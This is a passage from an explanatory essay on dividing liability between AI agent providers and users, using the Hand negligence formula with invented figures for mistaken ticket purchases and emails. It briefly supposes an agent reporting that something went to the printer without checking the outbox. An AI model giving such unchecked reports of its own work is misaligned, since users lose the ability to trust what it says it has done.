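The provider is usually better placed to prevent the mistake. It can test the agent on thousands of ambiguous bookings and fix the software for everyone, while the designer can only fix her own rule. It also holds most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, argues that victims can't prove negligence when the design and safety choices are hidden inside a company. It proposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for catastrophic harm, but the problem of evidence also applies to a $420 ticket.

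Providers can also spread losses across their users. If 1% of 4 million users each lost $420 a year, the total would be $16.8 million, or $4.20 per user. Most people would find that easier to bear than a 1% chance of losing $420. In response to the objection that strict liability would inhibit innovation, the Institute for Law & AI points out that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

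One argument for holding the user responsible is that she knows the relevant facts, such as which Portland her client works in and whether she has sent the designs. If the provider paid for every mistake, she would have less reason to write careful rules or read the agent's drafts. The provider might respond by raising its price or by asking her to approve every action, and constant approvals would remove much of the benefit of an agent that works alone. Some users would also make false claims. For example, a user who changed her plans could say that she never wanted the ticket.

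A test from US negligence law helps to divide the cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose one in 100 unapproved tickets is wrong and the average loss is $420, so the expected loss per purchase is $4.20. If a user's time is worth $40 an hour, a 30-second check costs 33 cents and is clearly worthwhile. But if one in 1,000 client updates is false and the average loss is $300, the expected loss is only 30 cents, so checking every update costs slightly more than it saves.

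On these invented figures, an agent should ask by default before it buys non-refundable tickets, and a provider that leaves out the question should bear the loss. If the designer switched the question off after a clear warning, she should bear most of the loss. Responsibility for routine emails is harder to divide this way because reading all of them isn't worth the time. A provider could still make the agent check the outbox before it reports that something has gone to the printer, which would take none of the designer's time.
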